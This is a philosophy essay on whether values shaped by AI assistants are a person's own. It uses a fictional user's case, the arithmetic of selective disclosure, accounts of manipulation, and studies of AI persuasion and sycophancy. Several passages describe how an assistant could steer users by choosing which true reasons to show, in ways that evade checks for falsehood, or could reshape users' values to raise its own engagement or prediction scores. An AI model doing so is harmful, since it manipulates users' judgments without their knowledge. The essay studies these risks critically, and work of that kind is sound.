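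The inference from unnoticed changes to changes that people can't assess is weaker than it looks. The argument's condition is that a person be able, in principle, to become aware of the change, which is sensible and fairly modest. Evidence that people didn't notice an influence while it was happening doesn't show that they couldn't notice its result later. Helen might not realise for years that her priorities have changed, then see it at once when she finds an old diary. The argument needs a change that she would miss even if she looked for it, perhaps because each month's priorities seem to her to be the ones she has always had.

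In the commentary *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision-Support? A WEIRD Concern*, Aboodi objects that an inauthentic change of values may be a problem if manipulation caused it but is not a separate problem otherwise. Aboodi also objects that only certain cultures are concerned about inauthenticity and autonomy. "WEIRD" is a psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

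The objection about manipulation doesn't imply that a person's commitments are unimportant. In earlier work with Shlomo Cohen, Aboodi explains what is wrong with much manipulation by appealing to the victim's "deliberative project", the continuing effort to manage one's conduct by committing oneself to ideals, policies, plans and goals. They suggest that making someone less rational doesn't necessarily disrespect her autonomy, since that depends on how much being rational matters within her own project. This is close to requiring that influences fit the person, but disrespect requires someone who is disrespectful, and a project can be damaged when nobody is to blame.

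Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) reply in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that the problem is "more than manipulation", in the words of their subtitle. They maintain that an unnoticed change that alienates people from their practical identity is a problem in itself, and that designers of AI systems have to take account of it. Natalie's case is a good reason to agree with them. An electromagnetic storm reversed her values while she slept. Nobody manipulated her, but if she used to be as kind as Sally, something terrible has happened to her and not just to the people she goes on to hurt.

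Yet most unnoticed changes are much more like Rafael's than like Natalie's. People pick up values from their spouses, their colleagues and the towns they move to, usually without noticing, and it would be too pessimistic to count all of this as alienation. So Aboodi seems wrong if the claim is that only manipulation can make a change of values inauthentic, but right that a change isn't inauthentic just because it goes unnoticed. The disagreement is also smaller if one defines manipulation broadly, as Pepp and colleagues do, since a system that changes people's values because this keeps them using it would then count as manipulative even if no one intended it.

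The cultural objection is awkward for Buijsman and colleagues because they think people outside WEIRD cultures are especially at risk. They cite evidence that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to reflect American values. In Purposely Digital's newsletter post *Weird* (2026), Carter says that a model asked to describe someone tends to mention individual traits such as courage or intelligence before roles such as mother, husband or friend. A woman who thinks of herself first as a daughter and a mother might talk to such a system every evening and gradually get into the habit of asking what she wants before she asks what her family needs. If her culture attaches no importance to authenticity, it is hard to explain what is wrong with this change as a loss of authenticity.

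One answer is that she can complain without using the word. A practical identity can consist largely of roles and duties, so she needn't prize independence or self-expression to have one. She might say that she has become a worse daughter, or that she has drifted from how her people live. But both complaints are about the content of the new value. They would apply equally if she had changed after careful thought, and they wouldn't apply if the system had made her more dutiful. To object to the way she changed, she has to care to some degree about having a say in what she values. People in many cultures probably do, since people outside rich democracies also resent being tricked or manipulated. But whether they do is a question for anthropologists, and a philosophical definition of autonomy can't settle it.

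### A sincere conversion

Any requirement that values fit the person has trouble accounting for people who are right to change their minds completely. Owen grew up in a white-supremacist movement his father leads. He edits its newsletter, all his friends belong to it, and he expects to take it over. At university, some students he likes argue with him for two years. He checks the sources of his favourite statistics and finds that the statistics are wrong. He gets to know several of the people he has been writing about. Eventually he leaves the movement and loses almost everyone he grew up with.

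Owen's new values fit very badly with the commitments, projects and plans he had when he arrived. If that meant the values weren't his own, people with terrible values could never improve in a way that was truly their own. Neither Graff nor Buijsman and colleagues want this result. Graff says that autonomous people are likely to change their commitments in response to new experiences or insights, and that Alice may give up French as long as she does so knowingly. Buijsman and colleagues ask only that a person be able to judge whether a change fits, and Owen can judge that his change doesn't fit who he was, which he is glad about.

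Still, if values have to fit the person's old commitments, the test excludes sincere converts like Owen. If they have to fit the new ones, it includes Owen, but it also includes people whose values somebody has replaced wholesale. The contempt for weak people that neuroscientists implanted in Jason, for example, agrees with everything else they left him with.

It is better to look for fit in the transition. Owen always cared about getting his facts right, if only to win arguments, and he was loyal to his friends. Both traits helped to bring him out of the movement. He couldn't go on printing figures he knew to be false, and he couldn't describe people he ate with as enemies. Nothing Jason cared about helped to change him, and the neuroscientists erased whatever might have resisted the change. One could therefore require that something the person already cared about helped to produce the new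 value and could have prevented it. Owen's respect for facts would have kept him in the movement if the statistics had been sound. But this requirement is close to asking whether the change was a response to reasons, so in cases like Owen's it adds little to that test.

The demand for fit may also be too strict. A farmer who has never thought about what his animals feel might hear a cow calling for her calf all night and see for the first time that her distress matters. Wolf would say that he has recognised something good or bad that was there all along, and it seems perverse to tell him that the concern isn't his because it matches none of his earlier commitments. The feeling may pass, though. If it has gone by the end of the week, he was in a mood, much like the man who gave his money elsewhere because the vivid description of starving children moved him. If he still thinks a month later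 that the cow's distress is a reason to change how he farms, the concern has become one of his commitments, and he will have to fit it in with the others.

Fit matters more when a person's reasons don't settle what to do. Owen had decisive reasons to leave the movement, whereas Alice has good reasons both to learn French and to go dancing. If her feed keeps playing on her insecurity and she drifts away from French, she still acts on a genuine reason every evening. But she loses something, because she no longer considers the commitment that would have decided between the two good options.

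Helen is more like Alice than like Owen. She had given her career about fifteen years, and those years had created new reasons: half-built projects, junior engineers who relied on her, a plan to run the department. In variant A she knew all this, her son's silence gave her a serious reason to think again, and she gave up the plan with some regret. In variant C nothing of the kind happened. She doesn't have to be able to name the day her priorities changed, since hardly anyone could. But if she knowingly gave up the old commitment, she should at least recognise that she did. In variant C she might be surprised to hear how much she once wanted to run the department.

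## When an AI chooses which reasons a person sees

In variant B, the assistant controls only which considerations reach Helen. Everything it tells her is true, nobody flatters her or wears her down, and she weighs what she hears as well as she ever did. Influencing someone by choosing which true considerations to show or leave out is called selective disclosure, and it can substantially change the views of a careful reasoner.

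### The arithmetic of a one-sided selection

Suppose twenty considerations bear on whether Helen should put her family first. Ten favour family, and each doubles the odds that family should come first. The other ten favour her career, and each halves the odds. All twenty are independent, so the weight of one doesn't depend on which others she has seen. Helen starts at even odds. If she sees all twenty, the doublings and halvings cancel out and she ends at even odds.

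Suppose the assistant shows her six reasons that favour family and two that favour her career. Six doublings take her odds to 64 to 1, and two halvings bring them back to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent for family. If it had shown her two for family and six for career, she would have ended at 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. The assistant can bring her close to certainty in either direction by choosing from the same evenly balanced set, without saying anything false.

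The assistant can steer Helen because she responds correctly at each step, and the more fully she responds to each reason, the further its selection of reasons can move her. A reader who ignored every reason would stay at 50 per cent, and one who multiplied or divided the odds by only 1.2 each time would reach about 67 per cent.

She can't tell from the list that anyone has tilted it. Eight points to none might have made her suspicious, but six to two looks like a fair report of a reasonably clear case. It could even be a fair report, since an assistant that drew eight of the twenty points at random would produce exactly this split about one time in thirteen.

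If Helen knew how the assistant chose what to show her, she should respond very differently. Suppose she knows that there are twenty considerations, and that the assistant shows six for family and two for career whenever it can find that many. She can then infer from the split only that at least six of the twenty favour family and at least two favour her career. If we treat each consideration as a clue that is right two times out of three, which gives it the same weight as before, her probability should rise from 50 per cent to about 59 instead of 94.

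*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines a closely related mistake. An imaginary reasoner who follows the rules of probability perfectly tells a chatbot its current hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit. If the reasoner takes these for a fair sample of the world, it grows more confident without getting closer to the truth, even with no wishful thinking. Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. Among those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used a chatbot with no special instructions. The task was abstract and participants had little at stake, so the result is better evidence for the argument about probability than for any claim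 about values.

The arithmetic is also a limited model of Helen's judgement. It assumes that there is a correct ranking for her to be 94 per cent sure of, but there may be no correct ranking if both lives are good. Her reasons also aren't independent, since the salary matters more because her mother needs care. A promise to her son might rule an option out altogether instead of just adding weight to the other side. And she could become convinced that family should come first without coming to feel or plan accordingly, and then she wouldn't yet value it more.

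So the numbers apply best to the beliefs behind her ranking, such as whether her son would be happier if she were at home. The point about the ranking itself is weaker: if it depends on what she sees, whoever controls what she sees has some control over the ranking.

### Why Helen passes

Helen would act on the cost of her mother's care if anyone raised it, so she passes both Fischer and Ravizza's test and Todd and Tognazzini's stricter one, unless we count the assistant as part of the mechanism behind her decision. Both tests concern control, but hiding reasons mostly affects what a person knows.

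A doctor prescribes penicillin after someone has removed the allergy note from the patient's file. She has full control over what she prescribes, but we excuse her because she didn't know about the allergy and had no reason to suspect it.

Helen's ignorance is less clear-cut. She knows what her mother's care costs, because she pays some of the bills. But in the six months she spent using the assistant to think about her life, that cost never came up alongside the directorship. Her problem is closer to inattention than to ignorance, and it is harder to say when inattention excuses a person, especially when someone else has been directing their attention.

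### Responsibility for acting on manipulated information

The philosopher Todd Long, in *Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness, Moral Responsibility, and Manipulation*, defends the view that people can be responsible for what they do on the basis of manipulated information. He returned to the subject in *Information Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2014). In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the case for the view goes like this:

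1. People have guidance control when they act from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.
2. Someone who manipulates their information changes what the mechanism has to work with, but leaves the mechanism as it was.
3. So they still have guidance control.
4. If they also knew enough about what they were doing, they are responsible for it.

Shakespeare's Othello makes the conclusion attractive. Iago deceives him into believing that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. He is surely responsible, because killing her would have been wrong even if Iago's story had been true. The doctor's case is different because prescribing penicillin would have been right if the file the doctor saw had been complete. A natural rule is that manipulated information excuses people only if their act would have been acceptable had their reasonable beliefs been true.

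Fischer and Ravizza might themselves resist step 2 when someone implants the information directly, but Helen's assistant implants nothing.

Step 4 is more vulnerable. *Socializing Responsibility* argues that people may believe virtuously but falsely, because the cues we use to decide whom to rely on are spread across society. It also argues that institutions may be responsible when individuals fail the epistemic condition. Helen had good grounds for trusting the assistant, since it was accurate whenever she checked and mentioned a couple of points on the other side. If she still overlooked something important, much of the responsibility may lie with the company that built the assistant.

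Others would object to the manipulation itself, whatever Helen knew. The manipulator-focused views that De Marco and Cyr criticise would excuse her only if somebody intended the selection. *Manipulation and mitigation* discusses Patrick Todd's proposal that critics of compatibilism need only show that manipulated people are less responsible than they would otherwise have been, not that they lack responsibility altogether. Reduced responsibility seems about right for Helen. If she leaves a colleague to finish a project alone, she has to answer for it, but she has a partial excuse because she never saw the case for staying.

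Even if Long is right, it doesn't follow that Helen is the author of her value. To be its author, she would need to have been able to reason her way to rejecting it. But as long as the assistant kept choosing which reasons she saw in the same way, careful thought would always have led her to the same value.

### Withholding the truth for someone's own good

Some people hide true considerations with good intentions. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the example of Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him wary of her strongly pro-choice position. She accepts the facts but thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

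- The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
- The persuader believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
- The persuader knows of something true that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
- The persuader deliberately leaves this out for fear that it would mislead.
- The other person has no compelling reason to expect such omissions.

Breakey thinks Anna probably wrongs Bob. Bob hasn't consented to her strategy, which works only because he doesn't know about it. She also takes over his reasoning instead of letting him make up his own mind, which weakens his claim to have determined what he later does because of the belief. Breakey cites George Tsai, who argues that in some decisions it matters both that the choice is right and that it counts as one's own.

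Bob's belief is also fragile, even if it is true, because he doesn't know the full case and may give it up when he learns the hidden facts. For example, the twelve considerations that Helen hasn't seen include four for family and eight for her career, and seeing them would take her from 94 per cent back to even odds.

Helen's case fits the definition if someone takes Anna's role. Suppose the company's managers sincerely believe that people work too much, and they instruct the assistant not to bring up salaries or promotions when a user talks about home. They might say the assistant didn't have room to mention everything, and Breakey does allow persuaders to focus on the points they consider strongest. But he adds that this excuse doesn't hold in long or repeated discussions, and Helen and the assistant talked in the evenings for six months.

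The managers might also point out that Helen already knew what her mother's care cost. Breakey thinks that leaving out what the other person already knows isn't plausibly manipulation, because that person can bring it up. But that reason doesn't seem to hold for Helen. She knew about the bills but hadn't connected them with the directorship, so she could hardly bring up the connection.

The managers' good intentions are not enough either. Breakey grants that good consequences might justify the practice in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases, but he warns that people tend to overrate their own judgement, and so their right to manage other people's. In the numerical example, the reasons are evenly balanced, so managers who regarded the career considerations as misleading would be wrong.

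### What counts as manipulation

An assistant may also hide reasons from a user when nobody believes that doing so is for the user's good. Accounts of manipulation differ on whether this counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that even giving people accurate information might manipulate them, through the choice of what to present. Nutrition labels, for example, might subtly lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste.

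Some accounts treat manipulation as bypassing reason or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Robert Noggle treats it as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. Massimo Renzo defines it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short.

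In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is negligent influence. Manipulators choose their method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. On this view, a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about being elected is manipulating them.

| Manipulation as | Somebody planned what Helen would not see | Nobody planned it |
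|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, because she reasons about everything she reads | No |
| Pressure | No, because refusing costs her nothing | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she couldn't easily find out about the selection | Doubtful, since "imposing" an influence suggests a purpose |
| Trickery | Yes, unless the planner thinks the hidden reasons would mislead her | No, because nobody is attempting anything |
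| Interference with responding to reasons | Yes, if the aim is to make her fall short | No |
| Negligent influence | Yes, if the planner chose the method without regard to whether it reveals reasons | Probably, if the builders were careless about this |

On the trickery account, managers who sincerely think the career considerations would mislead Helen don't manipulate her, because they aren't trying to make her beliefs fall short of any ideal they accept. This is a gap in the account, since they control what she believes as effectively as cynical managers would.

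Klenk's account of manipulation applies most readily to AI systems because it doesn't require a plan. But his example of the politician shows that calling an influence manipulative can tell us little about whether the resulting values are a person's own. If the arguments are good and the voters also hear the other side, their concern for the environment is as much their own as any political view is, whatever the politician's motives.

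### Selection that nobody planned

An assistant can't tell Helen everything, so it might score the points it could make and include only the top five. If the score depends on whether users keep reading, dull but important considerations, such as pension contributions, will drop out for almost everyone. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that designers have an overriding incentive to maximise use, as a proxy for profit, rather than the benefit to users. Even when the recommendation stays the same, AI-written analyses of it can nudge people's decisions depending on which supporting points they emphasise, according to earlier work cited in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025).

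Helen writes at length about her son and briefly about work, so a system that personalises its replies to her learns to mention her son.

Training on approval can have a similar effect. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Batista and Griffiths suggest that agreeing with users earns higher ratings, which may be one reason chatbots favour confirming examples. The reasons a user gets then depend on what she says first. If Helen says on the first evening that she hates missing bedtime, she gets reasons to put family first, whereas a complaint about the school run would have got her reasons to put work first. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, a chatbot that samples to fit each user's hypothesis leaves the average belief across many users unchanged, but individuals can become surer of whatever they suggested. Testing whether the assistant favours family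 on average could therefore miss this effect.

Nora Ammann argues in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* that a system that predicts what people want can improve either by learning more about them or by influencing them so that its predictions come true. Suppose Helen chooses to talk about family on 60 per cent of evenings. A system that always predicts this choice will be right 60 per cent of the time. If its suggestions lead her to choose family on 90 per cent of evenings, it will be right 90 per cent of the time, even though it has learned nothing more about her.

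Ammann expects such influence to simplify people's values, because simple values are easier to predict. For example, an assistant might score better once its user stops trying new dishes and always wants a burger and fries. This can happen without anyone intending it. Ammann calls a change of values illegitimate when the person can't determine and correct its course, or faces serious obstacles to doing so.

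A commenter on the essay replied that systems needn't make people more predictable. The commenter said that most recommender systems look only for the item a person is most likely to engage with now, and the clickbait they choose may make that person harder to predict later. A system trained to maximise engagement over a longer period has an incentive to change people, but towards whatever behaviour produces the most engagement, which might be quite unpredictable. Ammann largely agreed and said that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the commercial setting.

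A more modest claim is more plausible. If a system's score depends on what people want, it can raise that score by changing what they want, and training may produce this behavior even if no one sought it. An easy way to do this is to choose which true things to mention, which a check for false statements would miss.

### Teachers, friends and newspapers

All her life, Helen's parents, teachers and newspapers have chosen what she hears. Nobody takes this to mean that she has no values of her own, so it may seem unfair to single out the assistant.

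Some selection is inevitable, but that doesn't make every selection acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes, even though passengers can't help bumping into each other. However, the example concerns only how Jones behaves. To show that Helen's value is less her own because an AI selected the reasons she saw, we need a difference between the AI and other selectors that affects whether the value is hers.

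An assistant that has the same conversation with a hundred million people may be a matter for governments, but Helen's ranking would be no more her own if she were its only user. Scale affects her indirectly if her sister and her colleagues consult the same assistant and so overlook the same things she does.

Personal tailoring looks more promising. In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) imagines Peter, a politician who uses only honest, well-supported arguments but shows each voter just the ones likely to persuade them. Mitchell argues that this misleads people, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker is giving them as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires. Suppose a driver asks me the way to the station. If I truthfully say that it is at the end of the next road, without mentioning that the road is one-way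 and closed to traffic from this end, the driver will assume that the route is open. Peter's voters similarly assume that they have seen more or less everything he stands for. He can't justify the omissions by a need to be brief, because online campaigns repeat their messages, and he could have used the same number of messages to show everyone all his arguments.

A printed leaflet has to give everyone the same arguments, but an old friend can tailor them too, perhaps better than Peter's algorithms can. If Helen's closest friend knows exactly which story about her son will move her, that alone doesn't stop the resulting value from being her own. Peter's voters are misled because they don't know he is tailoring what they see.

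Concealment therefore matters more. Readers of a newspaper with a well-known slant can allow for it. Breakey points out that jurors know the rules keep some evidence from them, and that customers expect a salesperson to praise the car. People who know they aren't getting the whole story can look for the rest elsewhere. Helen has no such warning, since she takes the assistant for a general adviser. But humans can put someone in the same position. Breakey mentions a best friend who sells cars, from whom one might expect more frankness than from a stranger in the showroom.

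Having no rival sources also makes a large difference. If Helen's sister mentions just four of the hidden career considerations, Helen is back at even odds. Most schoolchildren have several teachers, parents who disagree with some of them, and friends with other parents. A child in a closed sect has none of these, and we do worry whether that child's values are the child's own.

But rival sources help only if Helen asks them the right question. Suppose the assistant ends each evening by asking how she could be more present for her son. She then asks her sister how to put family first, not whether to, and her sister answers helpfully. People narrow their questions even without encouragement. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky showing that people search for phrases like "caffeine health risks" when they already suspect a risk, get results that match, and don't correct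 for it. Someone who shapes a person's questions can therefore limit the reasons that person sees without hiding any answers. Teachers also do this when they set a syllabus, but few people let a teacher decide what they ask themselves about their marriage or career every night for six months.

None of these features is unique to AI. The last three matter because each makes it harder for a person to discover that there are more reasons to weigh, and a sect leader can combine them all. A good teacher gradually makes that discovery easier. Breakey thinks it can be acceptable to keep some confusing truths from children, partly because their education should eventually enable them to judge for themselves whether withholding those truths was appropriate. An assistant that prepared Helen to question its selections would be much more like such a teacher than like the sect leader.

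### Repairing the test

The obvious fix is to require that the person has access to contrary reasons. Some proposals for training AI systems already include something similar. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, lists principles that favour presenting counterevidence and several perspectives and rule out undisclosed nudging towards a conclusion.

Access to contrary reasons does little by itself, because they may be behind a link that nobody opens. Helen had access all along through her sister. Requiring the assistant to present the reasons is better, but something still has to determine which ones. Suppose it shows her six strong considerations for family that each double the odds, and six weak ones for her career that each lower the odds by only a tenth. She ends at about 34 to 1, or 97 per cent. The list now looks balanced, but she is surer than she was with six against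 two. Equal numbers can also make a clear case look open.

Another repair is to require that a person would become less confident on learning how someone had chosen the considerations. People can do this to some extent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports experiments in which a warning that AI may present information selectively roughly halved the AI's persuasive effect. Also telling people which direction the AI would argue in made no significant difference. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a 78 per cent reduction when an interface exposed a chatbot's emotional tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation.

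But Helen in variant B might well have this disposition and never get to use it, because nobody tells her about the selection. She would then pass the repaired test even though the assistant was steering her. If the test also required her to know how the assistant selects reasons, she would fail, but so would nearly everyone else, since hardly anyone knows in detail how their friends decide what to mention.

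An AI could steer people by choosing what information they see even if they knew exactly how it chose. Economists study this as "Bayesian persuasion", in which one party decides what information another will receive and the other responds rationally. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* applies the idea to AI. Suppose there are a hundred women in Helen's position, and family really should come first for thirty of them. None knows whether she is one of the thirty, so each starts by putting the probability at 30 per cent, and each will turn down a promotion if that probability reaches 50 per cent. The assistant offers them a questionnaire that points to family for all thirty and also for thirty of the other seventy. They all know this. A woman whose result points to family correctly concludes that her probability is now thirty in sixty, or 50 per cent, and turns the promotion down.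 Sixty women do so, although it is the right choice for only thirty of them, and none would have done so without the questionnaire.

The commenter on Ammann's essay suggests instead judging an AI's influence by the values the person would have had without it. This standard would protect Helen from changes she would otherwise have condemned. However, it could also count against variant A, in which the assistant helped her see something she might have missed on her own. The commenter acknowledges that the standard might prevent beneficial changes.

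One could also ask whether the value would survive other fair selections of reasons. If fourteen of the twenty considerations favoured family, about 86 per cent of random selections of eight would mostly favour it too, so which one Helen saw would matter little. With ten on each side, only about a third would mostly favour family, and her near-certainty in variant B fails the test. But when the reasons are this even, any settled ranking fails, including one she reached after seeing all twenty. In that case she would have had to choose between two good lives when the reasons did not settle the matter, and making that choice would be a large part of what made the ranking hers, whereas in variant B she never knew there was a choice to make.

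## Evidence on how AI conversations change people's views and values

Many people, like the fictional Helen, talk to AI assistants about their families and careers, and researchers have started to study the effects. Most studies measure whether people's views changed and by how much. To apply the reasons-responsiveness test, we also need to know what changed them. A good argument and a well-timed compliment might change Helen's questionnaire answers by the same amount, but only the argument would do so by giving her a reason.

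### Value judgments in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

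Sharma and colleagues define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentic, or their actions less faithful to their values. The second of these, value judgment distortion, occurs when an AI shifts someone's sense of what is good, right or worth prioritising away from that person's authentic values. A transcript seldom reveals those values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, which they take to arise when people hand their moral judgments over to the AI.

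The rating is "mild" when someone asks once whether it was wrong to ghost a date and gets a confident verdict. It is "moderate" when someone regularly lets the assistant decide what is right, and "severe" when they do so systematically, for example by asking more than forty times whether they are a good person or by trusting the assistant's judgment above their own. If the assistant instead asks what matters to the user and helps them think it through, the rating is "none".

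Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for value judgment distortion. Of the three kinds of distortion, severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and under 1 per cent for software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use. Helen's evening conversations would belong to the riskiest category. Where value judgments were at stake, the assistant most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them.

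Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion, which they distinguish from what they call genuine moral learning. A conversation counts as actual distortion only if the user adopted a value because of the AI and later regretted or disowned it for that reason. It counts as learning if the user reflects on what the AI said, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their values, even if their position changed. They treat "I've decided" as a sign of learning and "you convinced me" as a sign of distortion.

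This rule relies on how people feel about a value afterwards, so it is closer to Christman's test of alienation than to a test of reasons. It can wrongly count persuasion by a good argument as distortion, because people say "You convinced me" in that case too. It can also miss distortion. Helen in variant C has no regrets, so her conversations could never count as actual distortion.

The ratings of potential might also miss Helen's case. Under the instructions, an assistant that mainly validates a user's own value judgments doesn't count as distorting them. That is reasonable for a single conversation, since agreeing with someone doesn't normally replace their values. But the assistant in variant C influenced Helen by agreeing with her only when she talked warmly about home. The study examined conversations one at a time, and each evening's conversation might look harmless on its own.

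In the December sample, the researchers found no actual value judgment distortion. They found actual distortion of actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations. In some of these, people sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me". The researchers warn that people may feel regret years later, or never tell the AI about it. Their figures therefore measure how often people put themselves in a position where an AI could replace their judgment, but how often it did so is unknown.

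People seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. Ratings fell well below average where there were signs of actual distortion of values or actions, which is expected because the definition includes regret. Companies use such preferences to train assistants, so Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores possible answers for this training. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how often such answers appeared. This kind of training may not push assistants towards taking over people's judgments, but it doesn't reliably stop them from doing so.

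### What makes an AI persuasive

Experiments show better what changes people's minds, because researchers can vary one thing at a time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again.

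The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, relative to people who had no such conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that many campaigners favour did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

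After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained.

Many of the models' claims were false, which makes it harder to conclude that AI persuades people by giving them reasons. 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than inaccurate, and accuracy fell as the models made more factual claims. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use facts and evidence, against 78 per cent with other strategies. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions is estimated to move people by about 16 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, since telling a model to use made-up information made it no more persuasive.

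A false claim that a policy would shorten hospital waiting lists isn't a normative reason to support it. People who believed the claim may have reasoned well from bad information, like the doctor whose patient's file someone had altered. Or they may not have weighed the claims they were given, and instead taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, but the difference matters a good deal for whether the resulting opinion was a response to reasons.

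The amount of material AI presents also seems to explain why it now persuades people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people by 4.6 points more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers coached the debaters and held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over them vanished. AI can also influence what people do with their money. In another of the paper's experiments, an unrestricted AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

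The clearest evidence that reasons can do the work comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI then argued against it, and participants rated their confidence in the theory before and after. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers removed one possible cause of the effect at a time:

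- They told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.
- They presented the exchange as a debate, to remove its friendly tone.
- They told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them.
- They roughly halved the length of its replies.
- They replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person.

None of this made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without factual evidence or arguments. It still told them that the theory was false, so its assertion alone apparently had much less effect than its evidence.

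There is thus experimental evidence that these changes were responsive to reasons. Many people changed their views because an AI gave them relevant considerations, and they changed them much less when it didn't. This is reassuring about people, many of whom had seemed unresponsive to evidence, but less so about AI. Earlier studies, cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' paper on debaters, found that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them, and selective disclosure works best on people who respond to evidence.

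People may also rely more on the source when they know nothing about the subject. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which 407 people considered a fictional scenario they had no prior knowledge of or opinions about. The results suggest that an AI assistant persuades people more readily than an expert does, even when it doesn't tailor its message to them. Participants who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but neither the assistant's warmth nor its tailoring worked by raising that trust.

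None of these experiments tested months of flattery. The closest evidence is a study by Cheng and colleagues, described by Sharma and colleagues. People who discussed real conflicts in their lives with a sycophantic AI, one that tells users what they want to hear, became less willing to repair the relationship. Being told that you are right gives you little or no new reason to leave a quarrel unresolved. If brief agreement can have this effect, variant C isn't far-fetched, though becoming less willing to repair one relationship is a much smaller change than re-ranking family and work.

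### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI can also change people's views while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had people write a social media post with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. These people were more likely to take that side in their posts than people who wrote unaided, and their answers to a later attitude survey also differed. Jakesch and colleagues call this influence "latent persuasion". It also affected people who spent five minutes on the post, which was ample time to write the required five sentences themselves, so laziness doesn't explain it.

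*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) examined how AI suggestions influence writers, using interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of writing, and took over from thinking up ideas and putting them into words. The writers didn't notice the influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

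The writers were right that they could edit the text. They could reject any suggested sentence, and probably did so quite often. But people reading a suggested sentence tend to ask whether it is acceptable, which is easier than working out what they think. A person can approve ten sentences in a row this way and end up with a post, and perhaps an opinion, that they wouldn't have produced from a blank page.

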